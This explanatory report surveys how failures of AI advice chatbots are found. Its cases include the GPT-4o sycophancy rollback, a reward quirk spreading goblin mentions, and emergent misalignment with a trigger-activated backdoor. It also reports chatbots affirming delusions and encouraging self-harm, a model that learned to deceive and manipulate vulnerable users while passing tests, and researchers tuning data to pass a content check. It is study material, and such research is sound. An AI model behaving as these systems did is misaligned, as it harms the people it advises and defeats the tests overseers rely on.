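# Unforeseen failures of AI systems that give advice, and how they are found

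## What is AI advice, and which of its failures are already on the lists?

People now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini questions they once took to a doctor, a lawyer, an accountant or a friend. An *AI advisory system* is any AI system whose output a person uses to decide what to believe or do, so the output affects the world only through what that person decides. The definition depends on how a system is used, so it includes both a symptom checker that a hospital built for its patients and a general chatbot that someone asks about a rash or a tenancy agreement.

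A *failure mode* is a recurring way in which advice goes wrong, as opposed to a single bad answer. *Harm* is the damage to the user or to other people when someone acts on failed advice. One often occurs without the other, since a user may ignore bad advice or misapply good advice. Most tests examine answers, so they don't measure harm, which happens later and elsewhere.

### From question to consequence

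For example, a sixty-year-old woman whose knee has ached for a week might ask a chatbot how much ibuprofen she can take. She doesn't mention her two blood pressure medicines, an ACE inhibitor and a diuretic, because she sees no connection with her knee. The model has only her question to go on and treats her as a healthy adult. It gives the usual over-the-counter dose, recommends taking the tablets with food, and adds in its last line that people on other medicines should ask a pharmacist. She stops reading at the dose and takes the full amount every day for three weeks. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, and combined with her two medicines it can injure the kidneys. At her next check-up the doctor, unaware of the ibuprofen, finds that her blood pressure has risen and prescribes more of the blood pressure medicine.

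No sentence in that answer was false, but she left something out, the model did not prompt her for it, and she stopped reading before the warning. The example is invented, but the pattern is common. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues (2026) gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 people and randomly assigned them to use either a chatbot or a source of their choice. The researchers read 30 of the chatbot conversations closely. According to a summary by Nature Asia (2026), participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes produced misleading information.

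*Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots* (Stanley and Lettie, 2024), a report from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, divides the software's part of the process into six phases. The system processes the input, matches it to known types of request (so that a high-stakes question can get a pre-approved reply), generates text, reviews the text automatically, passes it to a human reviewer and presents it to the user. A developer can put a safeguard in any of these phases. Few chatbots use all six, and a consumer chatbot normally has no human reviewer. All six phases are over once the reply is on the screen, before the woman's three weeks of taking the tablets begin.

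*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) uses "chain of harm" for the events that lead from an AI system's deployment to the damage. It counts a case as AI harm only if the system's behaviour is directly linked to that damage. With advice, the link is hard to see because it runs through a person's decision. The woman and her doctor, for example, have no reason to suspect a chatbot.

### How developers train and check a chat model

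In the first stage of training, developers feed a neural network an enormous body of text and train it to predict the next *token*, a word or a piece of a word. After "take ibuprofen with", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Formally, it minimises the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. This favours common statements whether or not they are true. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a profile of generative AI by the US government's standards agency, therefore treats confident falsehoods, or "confabulations", as a natural result of the design. In use, the software usually draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can get a good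 answer one time and a bad one the next.

A model with only this training continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore *fine-tune* it by training it further on a much smaller set of example conversations that people have written or approved, until it responds like the examples.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, each answer gets a score, called the *reward signal*, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics or code, a program can often check the answer. Advice has no such checker, so developers commonly show people two answers, A and B, ask which they prefer, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choice. In the standard version, the reward model gives each answer a number *r*, and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).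 If A scores two points higher than B, the model predicts that people will prefer A in about 88% of comparisons. Developers also use ratings from the product's users, and grades from other AI models that apply written principles.

All of these scores measure how an answer looks to the person or model reading it. They almost never reflect what happened afterwards, such as whether the knee improved or the kidneys were harmed. Pleasing answers are usually helpful ones, but where the two differ, the scores give training little evidence of which answer helps.

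Before release, developers run the model on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions with an answer key or a marking scheme. They send it dangerous requests and count how often it complies. They commission *red-teaming*, in which people or programs try to make the system fail before it does so in use. Often they also give the new version to a small share of users and compare its ratings and usage with those of the old version. After release, evidence comes from *post-deployment monitoring*, which measures the system's behaviour and effects in the world, and from any *incident reports*, in which users, clinicians, companies or journalists record a harm or near-harm that they link to the system. Apart from the freer kinds of red-teaming, the checks before release look for things that somebody has already decided to look for, and those decisions draw heavily on lists.

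### Who made the lists, and from what

A *risk taxonomy* is a published classification of the ways AI can cause harm. The largest, the MIT AI Risk Repository, combines other taxonomies. To build it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024) retrieved 17,288 records and screened 7,945, using a machine-learning tool to decide when further screening would yield little. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts' suggestions had added another 22 by March 2025. The team recorded each risk as it was presented in the source, then sorted the risks into a scheme that DeepMind researchers had published in 2022, adding or changing categories where a risk did not fit. The taxonomies of 2021 and 2022 are now out of date as lists, but the repository keeps their outline.

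The current version of the MIT AI Risk Repository holds 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies and frameworks (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, *The AI risk repository*, 2026). The first release, in August 2024, held about 770 from 43 (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025). The repository groups its risks into seven domains, which are divided into 24 subdomains.

Some of the selection rules matter for advice in particular. Slattery and colleagues excluded documents about a single sector, so even a detailed catalogue of medical or legal chatbot failures would not have qualified. They also excluded documents that were not in English. Of the 65 documents in the 2025 version, 25 did not describe their method in detail. The average document covered 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covered 19. Over-reliance on AI appeared in only 32% of documents, compared with 63% for unfair discrimination.

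NIST took a narrower approach. Its profile names twelve risks, which the agency chose with help from a public working group and public comments. It includes only risks for which some empirical evidence existed by mid-2024. That rule excludes speculation, but also any risk that nobody had yet observed. Politics can also change an official list. NIST is now revising the parent document, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), after a White House plan of July 2025 directed it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

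Hoffmann's list, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts harms by six mechanisms. Three involve intent: harm by design, misuse of a system against its developer's wishes, and attacks on the system. The other three are unintentional. An *AI failure* is an error, malfunction or bias. In a *failure of human oversight*, the person who should have caught the error does not. *Integration harm* occurs when a system works as intended but does damage in the setting where it is used. Hoffmann derived the mechanisms from more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies on news reports. She then checked them against a random sample of 200, and AI failures contributed to 89 of those. Hoffmann points out that journalists favour striking events and that some harms are never events, such as the slow effect of an AI companion on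 someone's friendships. A harm as ordinary as taking ibuprofen for three weeks would also go unreported.

Two other lists come closer to everyday advice. Stanley and Lettie searched the same database for chatbot incidents, kept 52, and identified ten categories of risk. One is "bad advice", which ranges from unhelpful to harmful if someone acts on it. IBM compiled a Risk Atlas from earlier research, real examples and expert opinion. Its entry *Incomplete advice risk for AI* matches the knee case almost exactly, because it describes a model that gives advice without enough information and a user who may be harmed by following it.

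Because these lists share sources, their agreement is weaker evidence of good coverage than it looks. The MIT repository includes NIST's profile and, since December 2025, Stanley and Lettie's categories, which are based on the same database as Hoffmann's mechanisms. Most of the material comes from what researchers and officials thought to write down or what reporters thought was worth a story.

The table sets out the failures that matter most for advice, with an illustration of each from the ibuprofen conversation.

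| Failure | How it might look | Place on the lists |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | The answer puts the daily limit at twice the true figure. | "False or misleading information" in the MIT AI Risk Repository; "confabulation" for NIST |
| Bias | The same question gets a worse answer in Tagalog than in English. | "Unequal performance across groups" (MIT); "harmful bias or homogenization" (NIST) |
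| Sycophancy | She would rather not see a doctor, and the model agrees that she need not. | No heading of its own at MIT or NIST |
| Over-reliance | She trusts the chatbot and leaves the packet leaflet unread. | "Overreliance and unsafe use" (MIT); "human-AI configuration" (NIST) |
| Privacy loss | Details of her health reach people she never told. | A subdomain at MIT; "data privacy" (NIST) |
| Incomplete advice | The model gives a dose without asking about other medicines. | An entry of its own at IBM; "bad advice" for Stanley and Lettie |
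| Misuse | Someone asks about doses in order to poison a relative. | "Malicious actors" (MIT); "AI misuse" for Hoffmann |

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this means being inaccurate or acting against the user's interests. Researchers had measured it in language models by 2022, and OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because of it. None of the 24 subdomain definitions in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* mentions it, and neither do NIST's twelve definitions. Individual entries in those categories may well cover it, but a developer who wrote a test plan from the definitions alone would probably miss it.

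### Rare, untested and undescribed failures

A failure can escape notice before release for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. NIST draws part of this distinction by separating unknown risks from known risks that are hard to estimate.

A *rare failure* is a known failure mode too infrequent to show up in a test of ordinary size. Suppose a model misplaces the decimal point in one dosage answer out of 100,000. Models are already known to make false statements, and dosage tests exist. But if a failure has probability *p* in each conversation, the chance that it never appears in *n* independent test conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For this error, that chance is about 90% with 10,000 conversations. A tester would need roughly 300,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once, while a service that answers a million dosage questions a day would make it about ten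 times daily. Testers can improve their chances by running more conversations or by steering the test towards conditions in which the error is more likely.

Running more of the same tests does not reveal an *untested failure*, one that somebody had described but that no pre-release test measured. In a trial by Bean and colleagues, models working alone identified the relevant medical conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. It was already known that people leave things out and that models answer anyway, but neither the standard benchmarks of medical knowledge nor simulated patients predicted the result. Another 10,000 exam questions would only have confirmed the models' high score. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) date from 2024 and stronger ones have since replaced them, so the size of the gap may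 have changed. Finding such a failure still requires someone to build the missing test, in this case one with real people. The test need not be large, because a failure that affects one conversation in five will almost certainly appear among 30.

An *undescribed failure* is one that was not on any published list before someone observed it, so nobody could have written a test for it. In early 2025 researchers fine-tuned a model on computer code with hidden security flaws, and the model began to give harmful advice on subjects unrelated to code. This is called *emergent misalignment*, which means broad bad behaviour that appears after training on one narrow kind of bad example.

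The MIT repository already had a subdomain for AI that acts against human goals or values, and this failure surely fits it. But headings that wide cover nearly any failure in hindsight. A more useful rule is that a list describes a failure only if a tester could write a test from the entry. A tester who read "AI acts against human values" would not know to train a model on faulty code and then ask it about something else. The rule leaves borderline cases, including "bad advice".

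Finding undescribed failures takes open-ended search, such as red-teaming without set targets, reading real conversations without a checklist, and collecting incident reports from users who noticed something odd. Recording how often these searches find a new kind of failure also helps to estimate the *missing mass*, the probability that the next failure observed will be of a kind not yet seen. That probability bears on whether any list could ever be complete. A failure counts as described once someone publishes it. Emergent misalignment is now described, so a company that fine-tunes a model for medical advice and releases it without checking for the effect has left a described failure untested.

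## Which failures came out of training without anyone intending them?

Developers choose the training examples and reward signal, but they have to observe the resulting model to learn how it behaves. Most surprises are minor and leave little record. In three cases, the people involved have published enough to show what changed in training and who noticed the result. ChatGPT began to flatter its users in April 2025, several OpenAI models began to mention goblins for no good reason, and a model fine-tuned on insecure code gave malicious advice on other subjects.

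### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In spring 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI updated the model every few months. Its engineers would try many small training changes separately, merge them into one candidate model and test it. The April changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

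Each change had looked good by itself. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user describes a poor business plan, and the main signal scores a frank answer one point higher than a flattering one. Three changes each shift the total 0.4 points towards flattery. An engineer who tests any one of them alone sees the frank answer still ahead by 0.6, but with all three in place, the flattering answer is ahead by 0.2. Reinforcement learning then repeatedly pushes the model towards flattery, so a small shift in the total can reverse the direction of training.

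Researchers already knew that approval data tend to favour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a 2023 study by Anthropic, the company behind Claude, in which models of human preference often scored well-written sycophantic answers above accurate ones that contradicted the user.

The candidate did well on most of its review. Results were generally good in the offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, and in the A/B test, a trial on a small share of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They reported that one candidate, called HH internally, stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

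The exception was a hands-on check that the company calls a "vibe check". The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH felt off. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI found the failure before release and overruled the people who found it. On either account, no release test measured sycophancy, and managers gave more weight to the favourable numbers they had than to the team's feeling.

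The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Willison (2025), a software developer who tracks AI behaviour, highlighted the case of a Reddit user who planned to sell excrement on a stick. ChatGPT called the plan genius and said it was worth $30,000 of the user's money.

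Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began to restore an earlier version of the model, which took about a day. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted what were supposedly the old and new instructions. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the old text told the model to match the user's "vibe" and the new one told it to avoid sycophantic flattery. If the post was genuine, the old instructions had made the effect of training worse.

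The rollback did not end the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Since March, Altman had been getting puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else ever had. HH was an extreme case of an existing problem, and so many people noticed it within two days probably because its sycophancy was so crude.

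OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release. It said it would announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

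OpenAI had not tested for sycophancy, although a researcher had identified the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021 and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, included an instruction to avoid it. The company was also researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of its release process. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, concluded that the company had not run the right tests. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, he then asked what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one.

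Almost any test would probably have caught HH, but an experiment from five months earlier suggests that a subtler version might have passed. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, the model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs and told others that a failed flight booking had gone through. The researchers then changed the therapy-like chats so that only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to pick out these users from hints about their character and behaved properly with everyone else.

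On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the manipulative models often scored no worse than they had before training. Adding ordinary safety training to the process improved test scores, but much of the manipulation remained. Because the users were simulated and the researchers had written the weakness into them, the experiment cannot show how often manipulation occurs in real products. It does give a reason to doubt that adding one test would rule out manipulation, particularly in advice, where the most easily led people may be few.

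### The goblins

In its first statement about the flattery, OpenAI had also promised users a choice of default personalities. One of these, Nerdy, later caused a much less serious problem. Its system prompt described a playful, wise mentor who loved science, and OpenAI trained models with a reward signal meant to encourage that style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the signal gave particularly high scores to metaphors with creatures in them.

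OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not look alarming, and the habit continued.

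Staff and users noticed a bigger rise with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where the words occurred. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere. OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward signal scored the answers with those words higher.

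That reward explained the goblin mentions in the Nerdy personality but not the remaining third, which came from users who had never selected it. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. All the personalities run on one network, so an adjustment made for one can change the others. OpenAI also described a feedback loop in which a tic rewarded in one round of training can turn up in the material for the next, because developers often reuse a model's own answers as fine-tuning examples. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

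OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the creatures out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction never to mention goblins or various other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that outsiders found the instruction in a file OpenAI had posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. Willison (2026) quoted it on 28 April, the day before OpenAI published its explanation.

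The mentions of goblins were harmless and easy to find, because users remember such an odd word and software can count it. OpenAI still took months to get from the first count to the cause. Suppose the reward signal for a cheerful personality had instead slightly favoured answers that left out the advice to see a doctor. Each answer would look normal, so users would have nothing strange to report. The investigation would also be harder, because OpenAI found the faulty signal by sorting answers according to whether they contained a particular word, and with an omission there is no word to search for. The habit could pass into the default model by the same route, and from there into the next model's training data.

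Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested how far such habits carry over to prompts not used in training. They fine-tuned two small open models to mention goblins, to be sycophantic, to cheat on coding tasks or to reason more briefly, under 15 different system prompts, and then tested the resulting 120 models under other prompts. When the training prompt was the bland "You are a helpful assistant", the goblin habit carried over easily. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under the training prompt and 50.5% under the others. Cheating carried over almost completely, at 87.9% and 87.1%.

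Habits learned under a more distinctive persona tended to spread less beyond it. The closer a prompt brought the model's internal state to its default before training, the further the habit spread after training, with an average correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other. This suggests that a quirk learned under a strong personality like Nerdy should have stayed fairly contained. The experiment did not reproduce OpenAI's reuse of answers, which may explain some of the difference from what happened at OpenAI.

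Earlier training also affected how far sycophancy spread. Before any other training, sycophancy taught under a special persona was on average 20.7 percentage points more common under that persona than elsewhere. When Zhao and colleagues first trained the model to mention goblins with no system prompt, the gap fell to 7.4 points, so harmless training had made the sycophancy spread further beyond the persona. The models were small and the behaviours were taught deliberately, so the figures will not carry over to ChatGPT, but the direction of the effect suggests that testing each stage of training separately can miss problems like this.

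The general cause of the goblin habit was already on a list. Researchers had written for years about reward signals that favour something other than what their designers meant. But no list would have led a tester to count goblins, so the habit was an undescribed failure by the standard of whether someone could have written the test in advance.

### Bad code and bad advice

Sycophancy and goblins at least resembled something that the reward signal had favoured, but emergent misalignment was stranger. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 exchanges in which a user asks for ordinary help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The researchers removed comments and searched for telltale words so that the examples contained no explicit sign of bad intent.

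The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected. In reply to questions unrelated to programming, it also argued that AI should enslave humans, acted deceptively and gave malicious advice. A user who asked for a quick way to make money might get a suggestion involving violence. The team had surveyed other researchers, who failed to predict the result.

Several comparisons narrow down the cause:

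- The team kept the same flawed code but changed the requests, so that users asked for it for a legitimate reason such as a computer security class. The broad misbehaviour did not appear, so the code alone could not be responsible.
- A "jailbroken" model, trained to comply with harmful requests, behaved very differently from the insecure-code model.
- Showing a model the flawed code inside a conversation, without any fine-tuning, did not produce the effect.
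- Fine-tuning on lists of numbers with sinister associations did produce it. Lists generated without the sinister instructions did not.

The team also built a version that misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. A tester who did not know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

One explanation is that training makes flawed code more likely by strengthening a general tendency to answer like someone careless or hostile, which affects every subject, because this is easier than adjusting the model's knowledge of code. OpenAI researchers later found internal features that matched this explanation. Those most strongly tied to the behaviour included a "toxic persona" and "sarcastic advice". The classroom comparison also fits, since a helpful teacher might write the same code. Other researchers put more weight on the context that the examples imply or on properties of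 the training process, and the question remains open.

### How the researchers came across it

The team found this by accident. In autumn 2024 it was studying whether models can describe habits they have learned in training, and it had already submitted a paper on the subject. It decided to strengthen the paper with more experiments before publishing it. One earlier idea was to test whether a model trained to write insecure code would know that it did so. The team had abandoned that test because OpenAI's automatic check kept rejecting the training file.

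One researcher tried again, removing the obviously suspicious examples and then having GPT-4o rate each remaining one from 0 to 100 for how suspicious it would look to a layman. The researcher then searched for the cut-off that would keep the most examples while still getting the file past the check. Keeping as many as possible turned out to matter, because the effect is very weak with 2,000 examples instead of 6,000.

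While trying out the finished model, the researcher asked it, for no particular reason, how aligned it was with human values. It rated itself much lower than the original model had rated itself. A colleague suggested testing this by asking for a napalm recipe, which the model refused to give. They then asked for three thoughts about humans and AIs, and after some attempts got a plainly hostile answer.

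The final wording of that last question gets a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time. Someone who asks it ten times has about a 40% chance of seeing one, and would have to ask it 59 times for a 95% chance. If the early wording worked about as well, a less persistent pair would probably have concluded that the model was fine. Nobody knows how many similar effects other teams have narrowly missed.

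### The dispute over emergent misalignment

*Nature* published a later version of the work, *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, along with a peer review file containing the referees' reports and the team's replies. One referee called the jump from insecure code to hostility towards humans very surprising and recommended acceptance, but another still had substantial reservations after two rounds of review.

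The sceptical referee first objected to the measurements. The team used eight main questions and 48 more that it had fixed in advance. On those 48, every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 3% of the time or less. Another AI model scored the answers, and models used for scoring have their own biases.

The team replied that two larger benchmarks also showed a rise in misalignment, and that they had checked a sample of the scores by hand and broadly agreed with them. They argued that the exact rate of the effect mattered less than its existence, because a model that tells users to kill themselves is a serious problem even if it does so only a few percent of the time. This argument is clearly right for an advisory system that millions of people use.

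The low rates in open models also depended on the model and the training data. The table gives rates from Chua and colleagues, whose follow-up work the team cited to the referees. The training examples were subtly harmful advice, except for the insecure code.

| Fine-tuning examples | Misaligned answers, GPT-4.1 | Misaligned answers, Qwen3-32B (an open model) |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 48% | not given |
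| Medical advice | 48% | 18% |
| Legal advice | 40% | 5% |
| Security advice | 51% | 14% |

These results also weaken another of the referee's complaints, that no company would fine-tune a real product on insecure code. Companies do fine-tune models on medical and legal answers, and some of those answers may be wrong. In another follow-up, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. Subtle errors are also harder for people to catch when they screen the data by eye.

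The referee also doubted that the finding was new. Earlier work had shown that a single direction in a model's internal activity largely controls whether it refuses a request, so it was no surprise that narrow training could switch refusals off everywhere. The team answered that refusing is about harmful requests, whereas its models gave harmful answers to harmless ones, which include requests for ordinary advice. The team's position is stronger. The comparison with jailbroken models supports it, and so does the napalm question, where the first misaligned model refused a dangerous request and then answered an innocent question with hostility.

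A more damaging criticism came from Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), who in *Position* fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on odd but harmless material. They trained one model on examples of unpopular tastes in art and design, and another on toilet humour and similar material. When the models answered unrelated questions, 5.88% and 4.52% of their coherent answers, respectively, counted as misaligned. These rates are as high as some that other researchers had attributed to bad training data. They suggest that any unusual fine-tuning may slightly erode a model's earlier training, with no hostile persona involved.

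They also scored the same set of answers repeatedly, changing the AI judge and the treatment of borderline scores. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A difference of a few percentage points between two studies may therefore come entirely from how the answers were scored.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, set out to fix these problems. Three of the six researchers had also worked on the critique. Their benchmark has 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and dangerous content. It leaves out items on the same subject as the fine-tuning data and checks separately whether the model has merely become less capable. They used it to test eight open models fine-tuned on 13 sets of training data. For 12 of the sets, they also trained a comparison model on the same prompts with good answers. The comparison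 models showed almost no increase in misalignment, which rules out fine-tuning in itself as the cause. Each combination of model and data was trained only once, so some of the smaller differences between models could be due to chance.

The two results are compatible because the comparison models learned from ordinary good answers, while Gupta's learned from strange ones. Strange data can apparently have some of the same effects as harmful data. This weakens the claim that low rates reveal a malicious persona. It also makes the problem harder for a company building an advisory system, because removing all the bad advice from the training data would not be enough to solve it.

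Domingues and colleagues also found that models with the same overall rate of misalignment could behave badly in different ways. Earlier work had suggested this, since training on insecure code tended to produce models that seek control or violate privacy, while training on incorrect advice tended to produce models that directly recommend harmful things. A hospital could not tell from a single misalignment score which kind of bad behavior its model was prone to.

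The effect has limits. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples and found that misalignment appeared only when about 75% of the insecure-code data was bad, compared with 25% for medical advice. A short round of further training on good examples, even from another subject, reduced the misalignment substantially. Some remedies only hide it, so the model passes the standard tests but still misbehaves when a conversation resembles its training data.

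## Which failures appeared only when people used the advice?

Anyone who knew to count mentions of goblins, or to ask a fine-tuned model what it thought of humans, could find those failures in the answers. Other failures build up over weeks of conversation or depend on something about the user that the answer doesn't reveal, so a grader who reads one answer at a time may mark every answer as good. Doctors, relatives and journalists were the first to notice some of these failures, and researchers found others by studying what people did with the advice.

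### Conversations that built up delusions

A *delusion* is a fixed belief that a person keeps despite evidence against it. In August 2023 Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, predicted that chatbots could reinforce delusions, as Futurism later reported. His editorial gave invented examples, including someone who stays up all night with a chatbot, develops a theory for saving the planet and emails it to Al Gore. This failure was untested, but the editorial described it in enough detail for a tester to turn it into a test conversation. However, a tester would have needed to read the editorial, because the nearest headings in the risk taxonomies, such as "overreliance and unsafe use", would hardly have led them to the same idea.

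Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* reports that users, and especially their relatives, had been contacting Østergaard about the danger since 2023. International media then described people who had apparently developed severe delusions after long and intensive chatbot use, in some cases with fatal results. Østergaard called on clinicians to publish case reports.

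*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) was one of the first case reports of psychosis associated with chatbot use. It describes a 26-year-old woman with a history of depression, anxiety and attention deficit disorder who developed psychosis for the first time and believed that she was in contact with a dead relative through ChatGPT. In other cases the delusions came first. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages. He began spending most evenings with a chatbot while his treatment was having little effect.

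Few of these reports quote the chatbot. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) does, because the patient shared a transcript. He was in his thirties and had no psychiatric history. After taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event, he slept about five hours in six nights and had long, intense conversations with GPT-4o. Some of its advice was sensible, and a grader who saw only those replies would have approved of them. It told him to get enough sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts.

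Elsewhere in the transcript, ChatGPT told him, "Your brain isn’t fried. It’s finally unboxed." When he asked what mania was, it replied that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was checking in and wanted care. It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic hospital doctors had prescribed. He refused the drug and said a chatbot's advice had influenced him.

Shah and Morrin say it is speculative that the chatbot played any role in causing the episode, and they think the drugs were the more likely cause. There is stronger evidence that the chatbot influenced the patient's refusal of medicine, because he gave it as a reason and the transcript contains the advice.

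Østergaard's team looked for more cases in the health records of about 54,000 Danish patients with mental illness. According to Futurism, the team found 181 mentions of chatbots in the notes. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences for 38 patients, most often involving delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. The count is probably too low, since a chatbot appears in the notes only if the patient mentions it and the clinician writes it down. But a note that someone got worse while using a chatbot doesn't show that the chatbot was responsible.

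*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, many of them members of a support group. The messages were mostly exchanged with GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 features, such as a chatbot implying that it is sentient, and used another AI model to look for them in every message. On a sample of 560, the model matched the majority human judgment 77.9% of the time.

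More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic by this measure, and 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Many of the sycophantic features look harmless in one message, but they may affect someone differently after hundreds of messages with nobody to disagree. The chatbots summarised what the user had just written in 36.3% of their messages, which a grader might count as good listening. In 37.5%, they told users that their ideas had great significance.

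After a message from either side that expressed romantic interest, conversations went on more than twice as long as they did after other messages. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already attached may talk for longer.

The researchers also checked by hand every message that the model flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in only 56.4% of cases, and it encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. For the 82 messages about violence, the paper gives two different figures for how often the chatbot encouraged the user, 17% and 33.3%.

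Everyone in this group had come forward because of harm, so the logs can't show how often other long conversations have the same features and end well. The studies do show that chatbots affirmed delusions and sometimes advised against treatment. But none of them compares similar people who did and didn't use chatbots, so they don't show how many of the patients would have stayed well without them. Mania makes people sleep less and talk more, so a week of all-night conversations could be an early symptom as well as a cause.

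Researchers have begun to test for these failures. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a test with simulated users in which chatbots were especially likely to reinforce delusions expressed indirectly. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test for behaviour linked to delusions, came out three years after Østergaard's prediction. The paper argues that testers need long conversations resembling those of vulnerable people, which general collections of chat logs do not provide.

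### The man who replaced salt with bromide

In *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), doctors describe treating a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history for bromide poisoning. He had read about the harmful effects of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and was surprised to find only literature about eating less sodium. He decided to eliminate chloride instead. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. He then came to an emergency department afraid that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily.

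His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

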